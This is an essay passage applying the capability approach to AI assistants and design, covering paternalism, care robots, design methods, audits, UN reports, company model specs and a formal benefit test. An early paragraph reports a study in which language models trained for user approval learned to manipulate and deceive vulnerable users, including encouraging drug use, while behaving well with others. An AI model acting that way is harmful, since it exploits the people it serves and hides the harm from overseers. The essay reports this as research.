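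*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem. Standard training methods assume that a person's preferences stay the same, but in the paper's model an AI system's actions can change the preferences by which the person judges it. The paper shows that training on the standard assumption can reward a system for influence that people would not want. It also compares eight objectives the system could have when preferences change, and finds that each either leaves room for undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. If the assistant serves the preferences the man has at the end, it gains by lowering his expectations. If it may serve only the preferences he had at the beginning, it can't help him discover that he would enjoy running a team.

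Language models have also learned to behave in this way. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models to get approval from simulated users, some of whom were easily manipulated. The models learned harmful tactics, such as encouraging a recovering addict to take drugs. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise them and behaved well with the rest, so an average over all users could hide the harm. Because the users were simulated, the study does not measure how often deployed assistants do this, but it shows that people's approval is a risky training signal for a system that can affect what they approve of.

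Aiming at options helps only if the measure of options does not depend on what the user currently wants. If a rule scores each menu by its best option, the man's score would rise from 4 to 7 when he came to like clerical work, although nobody had offered him anything new. Counting his job offers would avoid this, but it would also give full credit for offers he finds awful. Foster's effective freedom, which uses every preference a reasonable person might have, resists manipulation better, as long as the makers fix those preferences in advance and the assistant can't alter them.

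Even then, the assistant could nominally give the man more options and talk him out of using them. A similar but less sinister problem could arise without any persuasion. If he opens low-paid vacancies because he expects little, and the assistant learns from what he opens, it will show him more low-paid work, which will confirm his expectations.

### When results matter more than opportunities

These problems suggest that a helper should sometimes secure a functioning rather than only the capability for it. Sen and Nussbaum usually aim at capabilities to leave people free to live in different ways, but that reason does not apply to someone who cannot choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of infants, people with severe cognitive disabilities and people with advanced dementia. If a care home resident no longer understands what food is for, giving her lunch is not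 enough, and staff have to make sure she is nourished.

The same person may be able to make some decisions but not others. A woman with dementia, for example, may be unable to manage her savings but quite able to say which music she wants. A helper should therefore consider each decision separately, and a system that assists carers would have to do so repeatedly as her condition changed.

Children need some functionings now to have capabilities later. An AI tutor that let a seven-year-old choose never to practise reading would respect her choice but leave her with far fewer options at twenty. Adults can also lose skills by handing tasks to AI systems, but an adult can normally weigh that loss for herself.

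Some adult choices also threaten later choice. Mill argued that a person may not sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up. A similar argument might justify stopping someone from taking a highly addictive drug. But it could easily justify too much interference, because almost every important choice closes off others. A woman who has a child, enters a convent or trains as a surgeon gives up many other lives she could have led. The argument seems stronger when a choice damages the ability to choose than when it only removes some options. A nun can still reconsider her vows, while a severe addiction may leave someone unable to act on her own decision to stop. Boxing is harder to classify, because each fight carries a small risk of brain damage.

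Results can also reveal whether opportunities were as good as they looked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two spouses who could each hold a demanding job, but not both at once if they have small children or sick relatives to look after. If wives in such couples nearly always give way, that is a reason to doubt that both spouses were equally free to choose. Functionings are also usually easier to observe than capabilities. It is much easier for an assistant's makers to find out whether users got jobs than whether they could have got them.

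### Refined functioning

Sen calls a functioning described together with the available alternatives a "refined functioning". Fasting, unlike starving, means going without food when one could eat. Suppose two widowers eat lunch alone every day. One has friends who invite him but prefers his own company, and the other has nobody to eat with. Their ordinary functionings are the same, but the first man's refined functioning is "eating alone when company is available" and the second's is "eating alone for lack of company".

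The economist Marc Fleurbaey used the idea of refined functionings to argue against looking only at capabilities. Anyone who cares only about equal opportunity can say that people who have had their opportunities are responsible for what follows. A man who turned down a training course and is now destitute would then have no further claim to help. Refined functionings take account of both his destitution and the chance he had to avoid it.

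This would require an assistant to follow up. Three months after finding the man six vacancies, it could record what became of them as well as how many there were. If he had applied for none, the assistant would have a reason to ask him what happened, which a count of vacancies alone would not provide. Refined functioning is less useful for deciding what to do next. It does not establish whether a man who refused six good jobs is better off than a man who took the only job he could get. Someone still has to weigh the result against the alternatives, so the compromise preserves the information both sides want but does not resolve their disagreement.

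### Is the approach paternalist?

Rutger Claassen and Ian Carter both wrote about paternalism in the capability approach in 2014, but they looked for it in different places. In *Capability Paternalism*, Claassen asked how often a capability theory would have governments promote functionings rather than only capabilities. Defenders of the theory say this will be the exception. Claassen examined the exceptions that Nussbaum allows and sorted them into five categories that a capability theory can hardly avoid. Children are an obvious case. Another is dignity, since Nussbaum would not let a state charge citizens a penny for respectful treatment and humiliate those who preferred to keep the penny.

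Claassen worries that some of these exceptions tend to grow. For example, a person needs her health in order to use nearly all her other capabilities, and her diet, sleep and exercise affect her health. If a government may promote functionings that protect other capabilities, it could interfere in most of her day. He argues that three further decisions determine how far this goes: how many capabilities are on the list, how high the thresholds are, and how much responsibility people bear for their own choices.

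In *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, Carter focuses more on why anyone would promote capabilities. He thinks that capability theorists have two conflicting aims. Their wish to avoid paternalism gives them a reason to stop at capabilities, while their wish to avoid fetishism, or valuing a means as if it were an end, gives them a reason to care about functionings. If being able to eat well matters only because eating well is good for people, it is hard to see why a helper should be satisfied when someone can eat well but doesn't. Carter argues that the approach can avoid paternalism entirely only by recognising the non-specific value of freedom, which he had defended in his earlier book.

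His solution is consistent, but the makers of an assistant may not want to accept what it requires. They would have to give some weight to options they consider worthless or harmful, and they could no longer justify selecting certain capabilities purely by saying that those functionings are good for people. Nussbaum's list does not meet that standard, and I doubt many commercial products would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some paternalism may be unavoidable or even desirable, and philosophers have proposed conditions under which it is justified.

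Claassen's three decisions are easier to apply. Suppose a diabetic user tells her assistant to stop reminding her to take insulin. Her health supports almost everything else she can do, so a broad exception would allow the assistant to keep reminding her, and perhaps to start commenting on her meals. If the assistant's makers set a modest threshold and hold competent adults responsible for their own treatment, it would check that she understands the danger and then stop. If she became confused during the conversation, as people with very low or very high blood sugar sometimes do, it would have good reason to doubt that she could still make the decision, and to call for help.

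## The capability approach in technology design and AI ethics

Philosophers were applying the capability approach to technology well before anyone proposed it for chatbots. Ilse Oosterlaken, who trained in engineering and philosophy, gave one of the most detailed accounts of how technology affects what people can do. In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) draw three effects from her work.

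A technology can expand people's capabilities directly, as a bicycle does for someone who can ride and has roads to ride on. It can also change the institutions people depend on. Video appointments may save a hospital money and spare patients a long journey, but they also change how doctors and patients interact. If the hospital then closes its local clinic, patients without an internet connection are worse off, even if they have never used video appointments.

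A technology can even change what people think a capability consists of. Social media have done this to affiliation, the seventh capability on Nussbaum's list, by changing how people think about personal relationships. This makes progress harder to judge. Suppose a lonely man comes to think of a companion chatbot as a friend. He might honestly choose a higher level on the ICECAP-A's question about love, friendship and support, though he knows no more people than before. We can't decide whether his capability has grown without deciding whether a chatbot can be a friend, and we can't settle that with the questionnaire.

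Oosterlaken (2013), in *Taking a Capability Approach to Technology and Its Design*, argues that designers should keep moving between "zooming in" on the details of an object and "zooming out" to the network of people and institutions around it. Someone designing software for a clinic's video appointments would zoom in to check that it works on an old phone, and zoom out to ask how it will affect the clinic. In a booklet on the approach, Delft Design for Values (2025) adds that designers should first ask whether anyone needs the new product and who makes the value choices in its design.

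### Does a care robot add an option or take one away?

Care robots were an early test of the capability approach on AI. In 2006, the philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow argued that robots in aged care would probably reduce older people's human contact. Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson were more hopeful. *Robot Caregivers* (2010) proposed using the capability approach to guide the design and use of these robots, so that the robots preserve or expand the freedom of the people they look after.

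Suppose a woman in a care home needs help to wash. An aide comes at eight every morning and chats with her for twenty minutes while he helps. With a washing robot, she could bathe whenever she liked without anyone seeing her undressed, but the aide's visit may be the only conversation she has all day.

Nussbaum's rule against trading one capability for another fairly clearly implies that the extra privacy does not excuse leaving the woman without company. The home may bring in the robot only if she still has enough human contact. The rule does not specify how much is enough, or whether chatting with the robot counts towards it.

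A care home could let a resident choose between a robot and an aide each morning. That would widen her capability set, but only while the home employs enough aides. If most residents chose the robot and the manager cut the staff, those who preferred an aide would lose that option. Whether the robot adds an option or removes one therefore depends heavily on staffing, which its designers don't control.

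Evidence from Japan, where the government has subsidised care robots, is mixed. The economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka used regional differences in the subsidies to estimate how robots affect nursing homes. They found that homes with robots employed more care workers and nurses, mainly on flexible contracts, and had less difficulty keeping staff. This counts against the fear that robots simply replace people, although a larger staff does not necessarily spend more time with residents. The anthropologist James Wright, who did fieldwork in a Japanese care home, found that the robots there created extra work for staff, who had to move, clean, set up and supervise them.

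Mark Coeckelbergh's *Health Care, Capabilities, and AI Assistive Technologies*, also published in 2010, considers four objections to replacing human care with machines. A machine may look after a patient without caring about her, fail to provide the human contact that good care requires, invade her privacy, or fool her into thinking she is receiving real care. Coeckelbergh took these objections as reasons to work out what good care involves, and he used a modified capability approach to do it. He didn't think they were reasons to reject the machines outright. An overworked aide may also wash a patient without any feeling for her, and Coeckelbergh argued that a standard high enough to exclude the machines would also exclude much of the care people already give one another.

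Coeckelbergh is right to compare robots with the care people actually get. But if a care home has too few aides to talk with residents, a robot might look like an improvement only because the home was already failing them. The comparison should also include what the home could do by spending the same money on staff.

The people who provide care have capabilities too. A robot that lifts a frail man out of bed may leave his daughter free to spend her visit talking to him, or to keep her job. In 2011 the philosopher Shannon Vallor warned that carers who hand over too much of the work could miss chances to develop empathy, which people develop partly by looking after others. This is a reason to let the daughter choose which tasks to hand over, though she would still have to work out which ones to keep.

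### Capability sensitive design

Naomi Jacobs turned the approach into a design method in *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (2020). She started from value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues had been developing since the 1990s to help designers take account of human values. Critics had complained that it did not commit to any ethical theory, so designers had no principled way to decide which of people's values to support. Jacobs used Nussbaum's list of capabilities to provide one.

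Her example is an imaginary therapy chatbot for people with mental health problems. The method has three kinds of investigation, and designers can go back and forth between them. The chatbot details below are illustrative.

1. In the **conceptual investigation**, the designers work out whom the chatbot will affect and which central capabilities are at stake. Health and emotions are obvious candidates. Affiliation matters too, because a user might confide in the chatbot instead of her friends, and so does practical reason, because it might do her thinking for her.
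2. In the **empirical investigation**, they find out from the people concerned what these capabilities mean in their lives and what stands in the way. Some people may read poorly, share a phone with a parent, or come from families who regard depression as shameful. All of these are conversion factors.
3. In the **technical investigation**, they turn each capability into requirements for the product. To protect affiliation, they might decide that the chatbot should support a user's existing relationships, and then have it help her plan a call to a friend. For someone who shares a phone, they might add a lock and neutral notifications.

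Working from a list makes the designers consider affiliation even if no user mentions it. A user with low expectations might ask only for someone to talk to at night, and a team that built just that could leave her more isolated. But while users can explain what affiliation means to them, they can't easily persuade a team using this method that affiliation doesn't matter. Jacobs shows how the method would change a design on paper, but it would take a trial to show whether people got more from the resulting chatbot than from one designed in the usual way.

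### Letting communities choose

In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue that the people a system affects should decide which capabilities matter. They criticise Coeckelbergh for relying on Nussbaum's list instead of asking patients. More broadly, they object to the label "AI for social good", which is vague enough to cover both police reform and software that predicts crime.

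In the PACT framework, researchers bring community members into a project as partners before anyone has decided what to build. The researchers ask what people want to be able to do, which of these things matter most to the most vulnerable, and whether some would help people gain others, as reading helps in finding work. They compensate their partners for their time. The community's representatives can end the project, and the community judges whether it succeeded.

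Some of the researchers had tried part of this in Mumbai, where they helped run two workshops on tuberculosis. The discussions brought up needs that AI researchers would not have thought of alone. They say the participants were health officials, charities, researchers and other experts. They do not mention any patients, who are presumably the hardest people to recruit and have the most at stake.

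PACT favours settling disagreements through discussion that looks for decisions everyone can reasonably accept, rather than by a simple vote. A majority might support a polluting factory by a river over the objections of people living next to it, and Bondi and colleagues think those objections need proper weight. They cite vTaiwan, a public consultation programme that uses software to find common ground between opposing sides. If there is none, as might happen when a community accepts elephant hunting and the researchers want to stop poaching, the researchers may have to abandon the project.

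This gives users much more say than a published list does, but the researchers still make some value judgements before they ask anyone. Under PACT, each person's capabilities matter for their own sake, the most vulnerable come first, and a majority may not sacrifice anyone's basic entitlements. PACT would therefore rule out an AI tutor for boys only, even if a village council wanted one. These commitments seem reasonable and are close to Nussbaum's.

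The method also works best when a project has a definite community. A tuberculosis service in one city has patients, nurses and neighbours whom the researchers can find. A general assistant with users in a hundred countries has no such community, so its makers would again have to choose whom to consult.

### Auditing what an AI tool takes for granted

Ratti and Graves return to Nussbaum's list to examine individual AI tools. They hold that ethics is mainly about how to live, and that a person's capabilities determine which lives are open to her. A tool that affects central capabilities therefore raises an ethical question even if nobody uses it immorally, and it is ethically controversial if the effect is negative.

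They then raise an objection to their own proposal. Many AI guidelines consist of general principles, such as justice and respect for autonomy, and developers struggle to apply them to decisions about data and code. An instruction to protect central capabilities may be no easier to apply, and it involves far more theory.

Ratti and Graves reply that an auditor can break a capability into parts and look for them. She can ask which conversion factors a person needs to benefit from a tool, and then how the developers dealt with those factors when they built it.

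Their main real-world example is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, because the algorithm used healthcare spending as a stand-in for illness. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one has good insurance and a car, and her care costs $12,000 a year, while the other can rarely get to a clinic, and his care costs $3,000. An algorithm could predict both figures perfectly and still give the extra help to the first patient. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

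In Ratti and Graves's terms, the developers assumed that every patient had the conversion factors needed to use healthcare, such as insurance, a stable income and a nearby clinic. The tool worked well for patients who had them but overlooked many who didn't.

They also describe how an audit might go for a hypothetical company that delivers healthy meals to people with diabetes and uses an AI tool to pick suitable patients from their medical records. At each stage of development, a choice that looks technical can contain an assumption about the patients.

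| Stage | What the developers do | What they may be assuming |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | Plan to deliver frozen meals | Every patient has a freezer and a microwave |
| Collecting data | Leave out scanned records, which take more work to use | Patients in poorer areas have equally tidy records |
| Handling gaps | Treat missing test results as random | Every patient could get to a clinic |
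| Judging success | Rely on patients' own blood sugar tests | Every patient knows how to monitor the condition |

The developers would first document how they built the tool. Software would then use terms supplied by an auditor to flag passages in the documentation that relate to conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists inside the company would study these passages and discuss design changes with the developers.

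The reply to the objection partly succeeds. "Be fair" does little to help a developer decide how to handle a missing blood test. Asking why a patient might have missed it is more useful, because she may have had no transport, ignored her doctor's advice, or tested herself at home without reporting it, and each reason calls for a different response.

But an auditor could examine endless conversion factors, and the method relies on her knowing which ones matter. Searching the documentation will also miss assumptions that nobody wrote down, which are often the most serious. Obermeyer and colleagues found the flaw in the health algorithm without using the capability approach, by comparing its scores with patients' health. Ratti and Graves explain the flaw well in hindsight, but they haven't shown that their audit would have caught it earlier, or that it catches more than an audit based on principles.

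The audit also does not resolve the hardest value judgements. Suppose the company can feed only 500 of the 2,000 patients who qualify. It could choose those whose blood sugar would improve most or those with the least access to decent food, and knowing everyone's conversion factors would not settle the choice. Ratti and Graves accept that such trade-offs remain. They suggest that a minimum, such as one nutritious meal a day for everyone, could make the problem easier, but someone has to set the minimum and pay for it. For simplicity, they also consider only health, so they do not address conflicts between capabilities. Alex John London and Hoda Heidari, whose formal test for benefit also draws on the capability approach, try to state more exactly what is owed to the people an AI system affects.

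### The United Nations on AI

Ratti's later paper *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) separates attempts to build values into the workings of an AI system from attempts to judge its purposes and results from outside. Ratti gives the United Nations as an example of the outside approach, since it asks whether AI serves the development goals the UN already had.

The United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) is the fullest example so far. It takes its framework from Sen, who sees expanding freedom as both the main aim of development and the main way to achieve it, and it uses "agency" in his sense.

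The report's most useful idea for designers is a contrast between tools and agents. A tool such as email behaves predictably and leaves the choices to its user. Many AI systems are harder to predict or explain, may change over time, and make some choices themselves. A search engine that leaves out results in languages the user can't read is probably making the choice she would make. If it mostly shows her poor articles that confirm her opinions, it may be making a choice she would reject, and she may never know. UNDP does not conclude that systems should do less on their own. Weather forecasts help a farmer make better decisions without making any for him. A system that also translated the forecasts and sent out warnings automatically could help him more, if it was accurate and he trusted it.

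UNDP recommends building an economy in which AI complements workers, directing innovation towards people's opportunities, and investing in the health and education people need to benefit from AI. It also recommends benchmarks for AI's contribution to human development, alongside the usual tests of what models can do. One of its examples is a learning platform in Kenya that sends personalised lessons by text message, including in languages that refugees from Somalia and South Sudan speak. The platform has reached more than 20,000 children, though this figure does not measure how much they learned. Some of the children have no internet access, a missing conversion factor that the designers noticed and worked around by using text messages.

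For the report, UNDP commissioned a survey of about 21,000 people in 21 countries, which contain 63 per cent of the world's population. According to UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), the polling company GeoPoll interviewed roughly 1,000 people in each country between November 2024 and January 2025. It used web panels in Germany and the United States and telephone interviews everywhere else.

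About a fifth of respondents had recently used AI for education, health or work. In countries with low, medium or high scores on the Human Development Index, about two-thirds expected to do so within a year, compared with 46 per cent in countries with very high scores. Across all countries, 61 per cent expected AI to augment their jobs, 51 per cent expected it to automate them, and nearly four in ten expected both. Only 13 per cent feared it could lead to job losses, according to UNDP's *Human Development progress slows to a 35-year low* (2025), the press release for the report.

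Capability theorists have good reason to be careful with these figures, which describe people's expectations. UNDP measured agency by asking people how much control they felt they had over their lives and how much they expected to have in five years, when AI would be more common. Someone who has grown used to having little control may report no loss. The telephone survey also missed people without phones, who are among the least likely to be able to use AI. The survey is good evidence that people in poorer countries are hopeful about AI, but it does not measure what AI has enabled them to do.

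UNDP also reports that ChatGPT's answers to questions about values were closest to those of people in countries with very high development scores and furthest from those of people in countries with low scores. If a model's assessments of which options are good are skewed the same way, it may be least useful to the people who most need new options.

### What AI companies say they are aiming at

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Neither company presents its document as an application of the capability approach, and the documents' ideas about autonomy and welfare are just as familiar from medical ethics. Comparing the documents with the approach is still useful because they influence a very large number of conversations.

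In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's choices, including ones Claude would not make, and to "support their empowerment by default". It also asks Claude to consider a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as her immediate interests. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favour autonomy. Anthropic accepts that users may rely on Claude if they would endorse that reliance on reflection.

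OpenAI emphasized freedom more in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec. The company aims to "maximize users' autonomy and ability to use and customize the tool" as far as is safe and feasible. In October 2025 it added a section on real-world relationships, which discourages behavior that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

Like Sen, Anthropic and OpenAI accept that people may use their freedom in ways that do not serve their own wellbeing. Anthropic's test for reliance appeals to reflection, as does the process reading of "reason to value". OpenAI's section on relationships protects something close to affiliation.

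The main difference is that both documents put more weight on respecting a user's choices than on ensuring she has good options. Anthropic also writes of empowering users, which goes beyond respecting their choices, but neither company lists capabilities or sets a threshold that every user should reach. The autonomy in OpenAI's phrase is partly control over the product, and a user could customise an assistant exactly as she liked without gaining options elsewhere in her life.

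The companies also write mainly about how a model should treat the person using it. Capability theorists would also ask about people who can't afford the product, or who get worse answers in their own language. Even a user with access does not have the final say, because businesses that build products on these models can restrict what the assistant will do for her. And "long-term flourishing" describes how her life goes rather than what she is able to do. A model meant to support long-term flourishing needs some idea of what flourishing is, and will have to apply that idea whenever a user's request seems likely to make her life worse.

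*Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes that AI systems should actively support flourishing while each user continues to direct her own life. Users could choose an assistant that simply follows instructions, or one that supports their long-term development or holds them to their ethical commitments. This would return some of the decision to users, but the makers would still have to design the second kind of assistant, which requires a view of what development is. They would also decide which kind new users get by default, and many people never change the default.

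## A formal test for whether an AI system benefits someone

Developers who adopt a goal such as "long-term flourishing" still need a way to check whether their system has benefited a particular person. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2024) proposes a mathematical test based on Sen's and Nussbaum's work. London, a philosopher, and Heidari, a computer scientist, wanted definitions that both fields could use. They note that about half of the published guidelines for ethical AI do not mention benefiting anyone.

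The test covers everyone a system affects, including people who don't use it, such as a woman whose children install a surveillance device in her home or a job applicant whose CV is rejected by software before anyone reads it. For simplicity, London and Heidari consider only adults who are competent to make their own decisions.

### From resources to possible lives

Take an older woman who likes to read. The model describes her situation with five symbols.

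- **x** stands for her resources, such as her money, her house and the books in the local library. Information also counts as a resource. X is the set of all the bundles of resources she could get, for example by spending some of her money on a device.
- **c** stands for her personal characteristics, such as her eyesight, her strength and her knowledge of English.
- **s** stands for the conditions of her society, such as whether buses run to the library and whether custom allows women to travel there.
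- **f** is a pattern of use, meaning what she does with her resources. F is the set of patterns she can choose from.
- **b** lists the functionings that result. Each b covers everything she would be and do, so it describes one possible life.

The formula that connects them is

b = f(x; s, c)

Here c and s are the conversion factors. Sen's original formula had no separate term for society, so London and Heidari added one. At the moment of choice the woman can vary x and f, but c and s are fixed.

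Her freedom set Q contains every life she could reach this way:

Q = {b : b = f(x; s, c) for some x in X and some f in F}

This is what most capability theorists call her capability set. London and Heidari score each life in it in two ways.

The first score, r(b), gives her level of each basic capability. With Nussbaum's list, r(b) would be ten numbers. A second list, θ, gives the minimum for each capability, and Q* contains the lives that meet every minimum:

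Q* = {b in Q : r(b) ≥ θ}

London and Heidari call Q* her "real freedom". This is narrower than the usual meaning, which would include all of Q because she has the means to lead every life in it. Unlike Nussbaum, they use the same minimums in every society. They adjust them only for personal characteristics, because a profound disability can make some minimums impossible to meet.

The second score, v(b), measures how well a life fits the woman's life plan, the considered goals and values by which she judges how her life is going. It has a separate number for each goal that is an end in itself. Someone who fishes for its own sake would have a number for fishing, while someone who fishes to be close to nature would have one for closeness to nature.

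Sen had used a single number for v. London and Heidari use several because some people think that goals such as family and independence can't share one scale. As a result, v often fails to identify a single best life. One life dominates another if it scores at least as high on every goal and higher on at least one. M(Q, v) is the set of lives that no available life dominates:

M(Q, v) = {b in Q : no b′ in Q dominates b on v}

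London and Heidari keep v separate from a person's other preferences, which they call u. Choosing a pencil based on u does no harm. But if a person makes a momentous choice because of a strong desire that conflicts with v, London and Heidari regard that as a breakdown in the person's agency.

### What an AI system may not take away

In this model, an interaction is anything another person or an AI system does that changes X, c or s. It is permissible only if it meets two conditions.

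1. Q* does not become empty. The person must still have at least one available life that meets every minimum.
2. For every life in M(Q, v), the new freedom set Q′ contains a life that scores at least as high on each of her goals.

London and Heidari think everyone has an interest in being able to form, pursue and revise a life plan, and the first condition rests on that interest. The second rests on respect for the person's authority to choose among the lives she has most reason to want.

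Suppose the woman can live alone at home or move in with her daughter. Her family then installs a monitoring system, and she can no longer choose to live at home unmonitored. Help comes faster if she falls, but her friends visit less because they dislike the cameras, and she hates being watched. The scores are invented, and the minimum is 3 for both health and affiliation.

| Life | Basic capabilities (health, affiliation) | Life goals (independence, family) |
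|---|---|---|
| At home, unmonitored | (4, 4) | (5, 3) |
| With her daughter | (5, 5) | (2, 5) |
| At home, monitored | (5, 3) | (3, 3) |

Before the change, she could choose either of the first two lives. Both meet the minimums, so both are in Q*. Home is better for independence and her daughter's house is better for family, so neither life dominates the other on her goals, and both are also in M.

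The monitoring system replaces the first life with the third. Condition 1 still holds, since both remaining lives meet the minimums. Condition 2 fails because neither gives her 5 for independence, so the system wrongs her even though it has improved her health at home.

Scoring each goal separately changes the result here. If we gave each life one total and counted family twice, living at home unmonitored would score 11 and living with her daughter would score 12. Only living with her daughter would then be in M, and the monitoring system would pass the test because it leaves that life unchanged. With the vector, living at home unmonitored stays in M because we don't assume an exchange rate between independence and family.

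The family could meet both conditions by letting her switch the system off, since that would restore the first life. They could also replace the cameras with an alarm she presses herself. If the alarm gave her (5, 4) on her goals and still met the minimums, it could replace unmonitored living without wronging her.

Condition 2 is very demanding. If a device lowered her independence from 5 to 4.9 and raised family from 3 to 4.9, imposing it would fail the test, even though she might think the trade well worth it. The more goals a person has, the less often one life is better than another on all of them. So for someone with many goals, almost every available life will be in M, and almost any loss will violate the condition.

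The condition also needs a baseline. Suppose an employer's software chooses between two equally good applicants, and a manager would have hired the one it rejected. Compared with the manager's choice, the software's choice deprives the rejected applicant of a life he wanted, but hiring him would have disappointed the applicant who got the job. London and Heidari leave conflicts between people's interests to a theory of justice.

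Condition 1 is deliberately weak. It would still hold if the cameras drove away all the woman's friends and her affiliation at home fell to 1, because she could move in with her daughter. London and Heidari accept that an interaction may shrink Q* if the person gets something worthwhile in return, and they rely on condition 2 to rule out many of the wrongs that condition 1 allows.

### Weak and meaningful benefit

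A system can meet both conditions without benefiting anyone. London and Heidari say an interaction improves a set of lives if every old life has a new one at least as good, and at least one old life has a new one that is strictly better. The benefit is weak if the interaction improves only Q, judged by the person's everyday preferences u. It is meaningful if the interaction improves Q*, judged by basic capabilities, or M, judged by her life plan. They call meaningful benefit "assistance".

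A smart speaker that lets people play music without reaching for their phones is a weak benefit for most of them. Software that plans routes for aid after an earthquake can give people meaningful benefit by helping them meet the minimums for health and safety. A language model can also give meaningful benefit to a small business owner who could never afford a programmer, if it builds the web pages she needs and the business is central to her life plan.

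London and Heidari also describe a person in the early stages of cognitive decline who finds it hard to plan meals and buys the same groceries twice. A system that planned the shopping within her budget could help her stay independent, whether she loves cooking or just needs to eat. But once she depends on it, she could lose that independence if it makes mistakes, so an ordinary shopping assistant can become a high-stakes system without any change to the software.

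London and Heidari differ from Danaher and Sætra (2023) on what a person gains from an added option. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra include adding options among the ways technology changes people's moral beliefs and practices. London and Heidari read them as holding that any added option increases a person's moral freedom. Offering the woman monitored living as an optional extra would then make her freer, because she would have three possible lives instead of two. For London and Heidari, she gains at most a weak benefit, because unmonitored living beats the new option on independence and equals it on family, so M is unchanged.

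This may be a disagreement about words. In a 2025 reply, Hopster and colleagues call Danaher and Sætra's taxonomy a descriptive account of how technology affects morality. A new option can change what someone has to decide, as the prenatal blood test does, whether or not it benefits her. Carter would go further and say that the optional monitor adds to her freedom even if she never wants it. London and Heidari can accept that Q has grown and deny only that developers may advertise this as a meaningful benefit.

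London and Heidari's definition of improvement needs correcting, at least as worded in the 2023 version of their paper. Suppose a system changes nothing in the woman's life. Every life she could lead before is still available, so each has an equal, namely itself. Living at home also has a strictly better alternative for her basic capabilities, because living with her daughter scores (5, 5), as it did before the system. Read literally, the definition counts this system as assistance, and it counts the monitoring system for the same reason. London and Heidari do say that benefits to a person who can already reach every minimum should generally be judged by her life plan. That rule would avoid the mistake here, but the formula does not include it.

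The definition also excludes the people who need help most. If someone has no available life that meets every minimum, her Q* is empty, so there is no old life for a new one to improve on. Lifting her above the minimums would not count as a benefit, although London and Heidari regard this as the most significant benefit. Requiring the new set to contain a life that nothing in the old set equalled or bettered would fix both problems. The definition based on life plans doesn't have the first problem, because it starts from lives that no available alternative dominated.

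### The wrong train

London and Heidari allow one exception to leaving people to make their own choices, and they explain it with a case adapted from the philosopher Alan Goldman. Two friends are talking on a subway platform, and one of them wants the A train uptown. Absorbed in the conversation, she says goodbye and jumps onto a downtown train. Her friend follows her, grabs her hand and drags her off. She is annoyed until he points out that it was the wrong train.

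He has acted paternalistically, but London and Heidari think he was justified because the case meets four conditions:

- He knows what she would choose if she could make an informed and considered choice by her own values.
- She doesn't know some fact that would lead her to make that choice.
- He can't tell her in time for her to choose for herself.
- The burden he puts on her does not outweigh what she risks by missing the option.

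The first three come from Goldman. London and Heidari added the last, which would rule out stopping the whole train or injuring her to keep her from boarding.

A chatbot that hides an option or quietly changes a plan would seldom meet the third condition, because it can nearly always just tell the user what is wrong, for example that she has the wrong train. A car, however, may have to brake before it can warn a distracted driver.

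London and Heidari do not want developers to build generally paternalistic systems, because a system will often misjudge what a person values. They are more comfortable with restrictions that people set up for themselves. Someone might install software before a night out to stop himself from sending messages while drunk, or ask for a filter that blocks gift-card purchases after a suspicious call. The gambler's year-long block fits this pattern if her first instruction expresses v and her later request to lift the block expresses only u, but we can't tell from the notation whether this is the case.

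### Paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination

Many AI ethics debates group harms to individuals under bias or unfairness. London and Heidari use their model to distinguish five wrongs, and the monitoring system can illustrate each of them.

The daughter's paternalism is unjustified if any of the four subway conditions fails. She may think her mother cares most about safety when her mother cares more about privacy. She may know that her mother prefers privacy and install the cameras anyway. Or she may have been able to explain the risk of falling and let her mother decide. In each case she is acting on her own view of what is good for her mother.

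Coercion works through a threat. The daughter might threaten to stop doing the shopping unless her mother accepts the cameras. Carrying out the threat would make her mother's options worse, and the threat is coercive if the daughter has no independent right to carry it out. A company that controlled access to most job vacancies could do something similar by demanding sensitive personal data from anyone who wanted to see them.

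A deceiver can hide an option, misrepresent the person's resources or abilities, or make a good option look worse than it is. For example, the daughter might falsely say that the system detects falls only when it also records conversations. London and Heidari mention language models that encourage users to think the models have feelings, which can lead people to confide in them or follow advice that conflicts with their own interests.

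Exploitation differs from paternalism in whom the interference is supposed to benefit. If the manufacturer persuades the mother to keep the cameras on because it sells the recordings, it is using her for its own gain. The same concern applies to social media companies that profit from keeping users engaged even when this harms the users' health.

Domination is the broadest of the five wrongs and includes unjustified paternalism and exploitation. It occurs when one party has enough power over a person's information or circumstances to get the choice it wants from her, regardless of her life plan. The party may have a goal other than money or her welfare. For example, someone who controls what a social media platform shows its users might use that control to build support for an ideology.

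These distinctions help because the remedies differ. Better information would end the deception about the recordings, but would do nothing for a mother who knows about them and can't manage without her daughter's help.

The two formal conditions do not capture every wrong on the list, though. Philosophers disagree about whether an offer can be exploitative when a person accepts it freely and with full information. London and Heidari think it can be if the terms are unfair. They try to explain this as a breach of condition 1, because affiliation includes being treated as an equal. But suppose a company offers a poor woman a tiny payment for valuable recordings, and she could refuse and still live above every minimum. Her Q* is not empty, so condition 1 holds. A rule against such offers would have to cover how the company treats her as well as the options she has left.

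### One set of goals at one moment

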